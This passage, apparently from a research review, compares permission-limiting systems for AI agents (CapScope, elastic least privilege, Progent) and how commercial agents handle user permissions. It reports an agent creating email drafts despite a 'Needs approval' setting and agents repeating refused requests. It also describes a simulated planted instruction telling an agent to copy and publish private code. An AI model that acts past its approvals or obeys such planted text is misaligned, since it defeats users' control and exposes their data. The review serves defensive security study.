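The drop from 33 to 3 shows why agents shouldn't share permissions, even within one task. Agents completed four fewer repairs with CapScope than with no limits, but with so few runs, that result is compatible with anything from a small gain in the repair rate to a loss of about 13 percentage points. Two of CapScope's seven failures happened because the model had omitted a permission the repair required. In three others, the repair worked but the run hit its time limit. Some of the extra time came from agents repeating requests that CapScope had refused,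 and Bouras and colleagues had turned off the option of asking a person.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege in October 2026. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can lease more, up to a limit its owner sets in advance. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time, an idea borrowed from access budgets for people. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission would use before it chooses an action, and it can return permissions early to save budget. When a lease expires or the budget runs out, the agent goes back to its baseline.

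The cost per minute is

cost = s × the sum of (h × w) for all leased permissions

Here w is the weight described earlier (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering). The factor h starts at 1 and rises when an agent makes repeated requests. The factor s depends on how many of three risky properties the session has: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. It is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, regardless of the budget.

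Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted text, so s is 1.5. Leasing permission to read the code costs 1.5 × 1, or 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later, the agent has found the fault and asks to write. Writing to a public repository adds the second property and raises s to 3, for the reading lease as well. Because the agent made another request recently, h for the new lease is

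1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30) = 1.22

The 0.25 is a surcharge for the earlier request, and it halves every 30 minutes. The two leases together now cost

3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3) = 14 units a minute

If the agent finishes in another six minutes and returns both permissions, the repair uses 93 units (9 + 84) from a budget of up to 600. Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. To save budget, an agent would therefore read first and request write access only when it was ready to write.

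No one has tested whether agents would behave this way. The figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the design. They acknowledge that an agent might ignore the costs, or save budget by leaving its task unfinished. They propose a first study comparing agents that see no costs, agents told to use little access, agents that see costs, and agents that see costs and have an enforced budget.

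The simulation also includes an attack in which a planted instruction tells the agent to collect and publish private code. The budget still let the agent hold read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, long enough to copy them. The ban on combining all three properties prevented publication, but it would also stop a developer from moving private code to a public repository unless an exception was granted.

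### How far products lag behind

Michael and Roesner found three main aims in the 21 proposals they reviewed between April and early June 2026. Twelve tried to limit the user's effort, 11 defined their rules formally, and 12 enforced them without relying on a model's judgment. None fully achieved all three. The review used an August 2025 version of Progent. The May 2026 version arguably comes closer to all three, because a model writes the rules and a solver checks every change.

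The five commercial agents mostly let users choose between frequent prompts and review by a model they had little control over. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created one without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Users could rule out unapproved drafts only by blocking the tool.

Once a user had let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner also found no way to revoke that permission within the app, short of uninstalling it. A new session started without the permission, but reopening the old session restored it.

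Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions later, while only six of the 21 proposals clearly did. The commercial agents change quickly, so some of the problems found in the May and June tests may since have been fixed.

### Who does the work

A task-scoped system removes the reason to grant too much access only if narrow access takes the team little time and rarely interrupts its work. Noyan's system chooses permissions for each task so that nobody has to, but the interruptions would remain. At 1,000 tasks a day, about 230 would lack a permission, and a busy team would soon ask for broader defaults. The company would also have to define roles, permissions and forbidden combinations of permissions. When Noyan applied the rules against these combinations without the model's predictions, the rules blocked 31% of one department's legitimate tasks, because the department's role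 included forbidden pairs of permissions that the tasks didn't use together.

Progent probably comes closest to removing the reason for granting excess access, because it narrows access automatically and can expand it during the task. People still have to write a company's permanent rules and approve expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Having users write the rules instead isn't promising, since user-written rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval in Yan's study.

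CapScope also doesn't require users to write rules, but it made these small repairs take more than twice as long on average, so developers in a hurry might turn it off.

Elastic least privilege moves the most work to other people. Owners have to set baselines and limits, and security staff have to set prices and label every tool. If someone wrongly labels a tool as unable to send data out, the system could allow the combination it is supposed to forbid. The budget gives the agent a reason to request less access, but it doesn't give the owner a reason to set a narrow limit. In the worked example, the owner's limit includes reading and writing all 50 repositories.

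### What a company trial would have to measure

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging these systems. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, the burden on users, delays, compatibility with existing IAM systems and the quality of audit records, as well as attacks prevented. To find out whether a prototype reduces excess access at work, a company would need to record:

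- the permission-hours that agents' accounts and tools' tokens hold before and after the change
- the share of tasks that agents finish, and how long they take
- how often the system refuses access that a task needs
- how many requests for more access people receive, how long they take to answer, and how many unnecessary requests they approve
- whether old credentials still work after a task ends
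- the hours that staff spend writing and repairing rules

The first item matters because Progent and CapScope could block every harmful call in the trial without changing permission-hours, so a stolen token would still give a thief as much access as before.

The company should randomly assign similar tasks to the new system or the old one. If agents normally finish 95% of tasks, it would need about 430 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%. It should also count how often people abandon the new system for a broad token, and include those tasks in the new system's results. Otherwise the system could appear to work well because people used it only for easy tasks.
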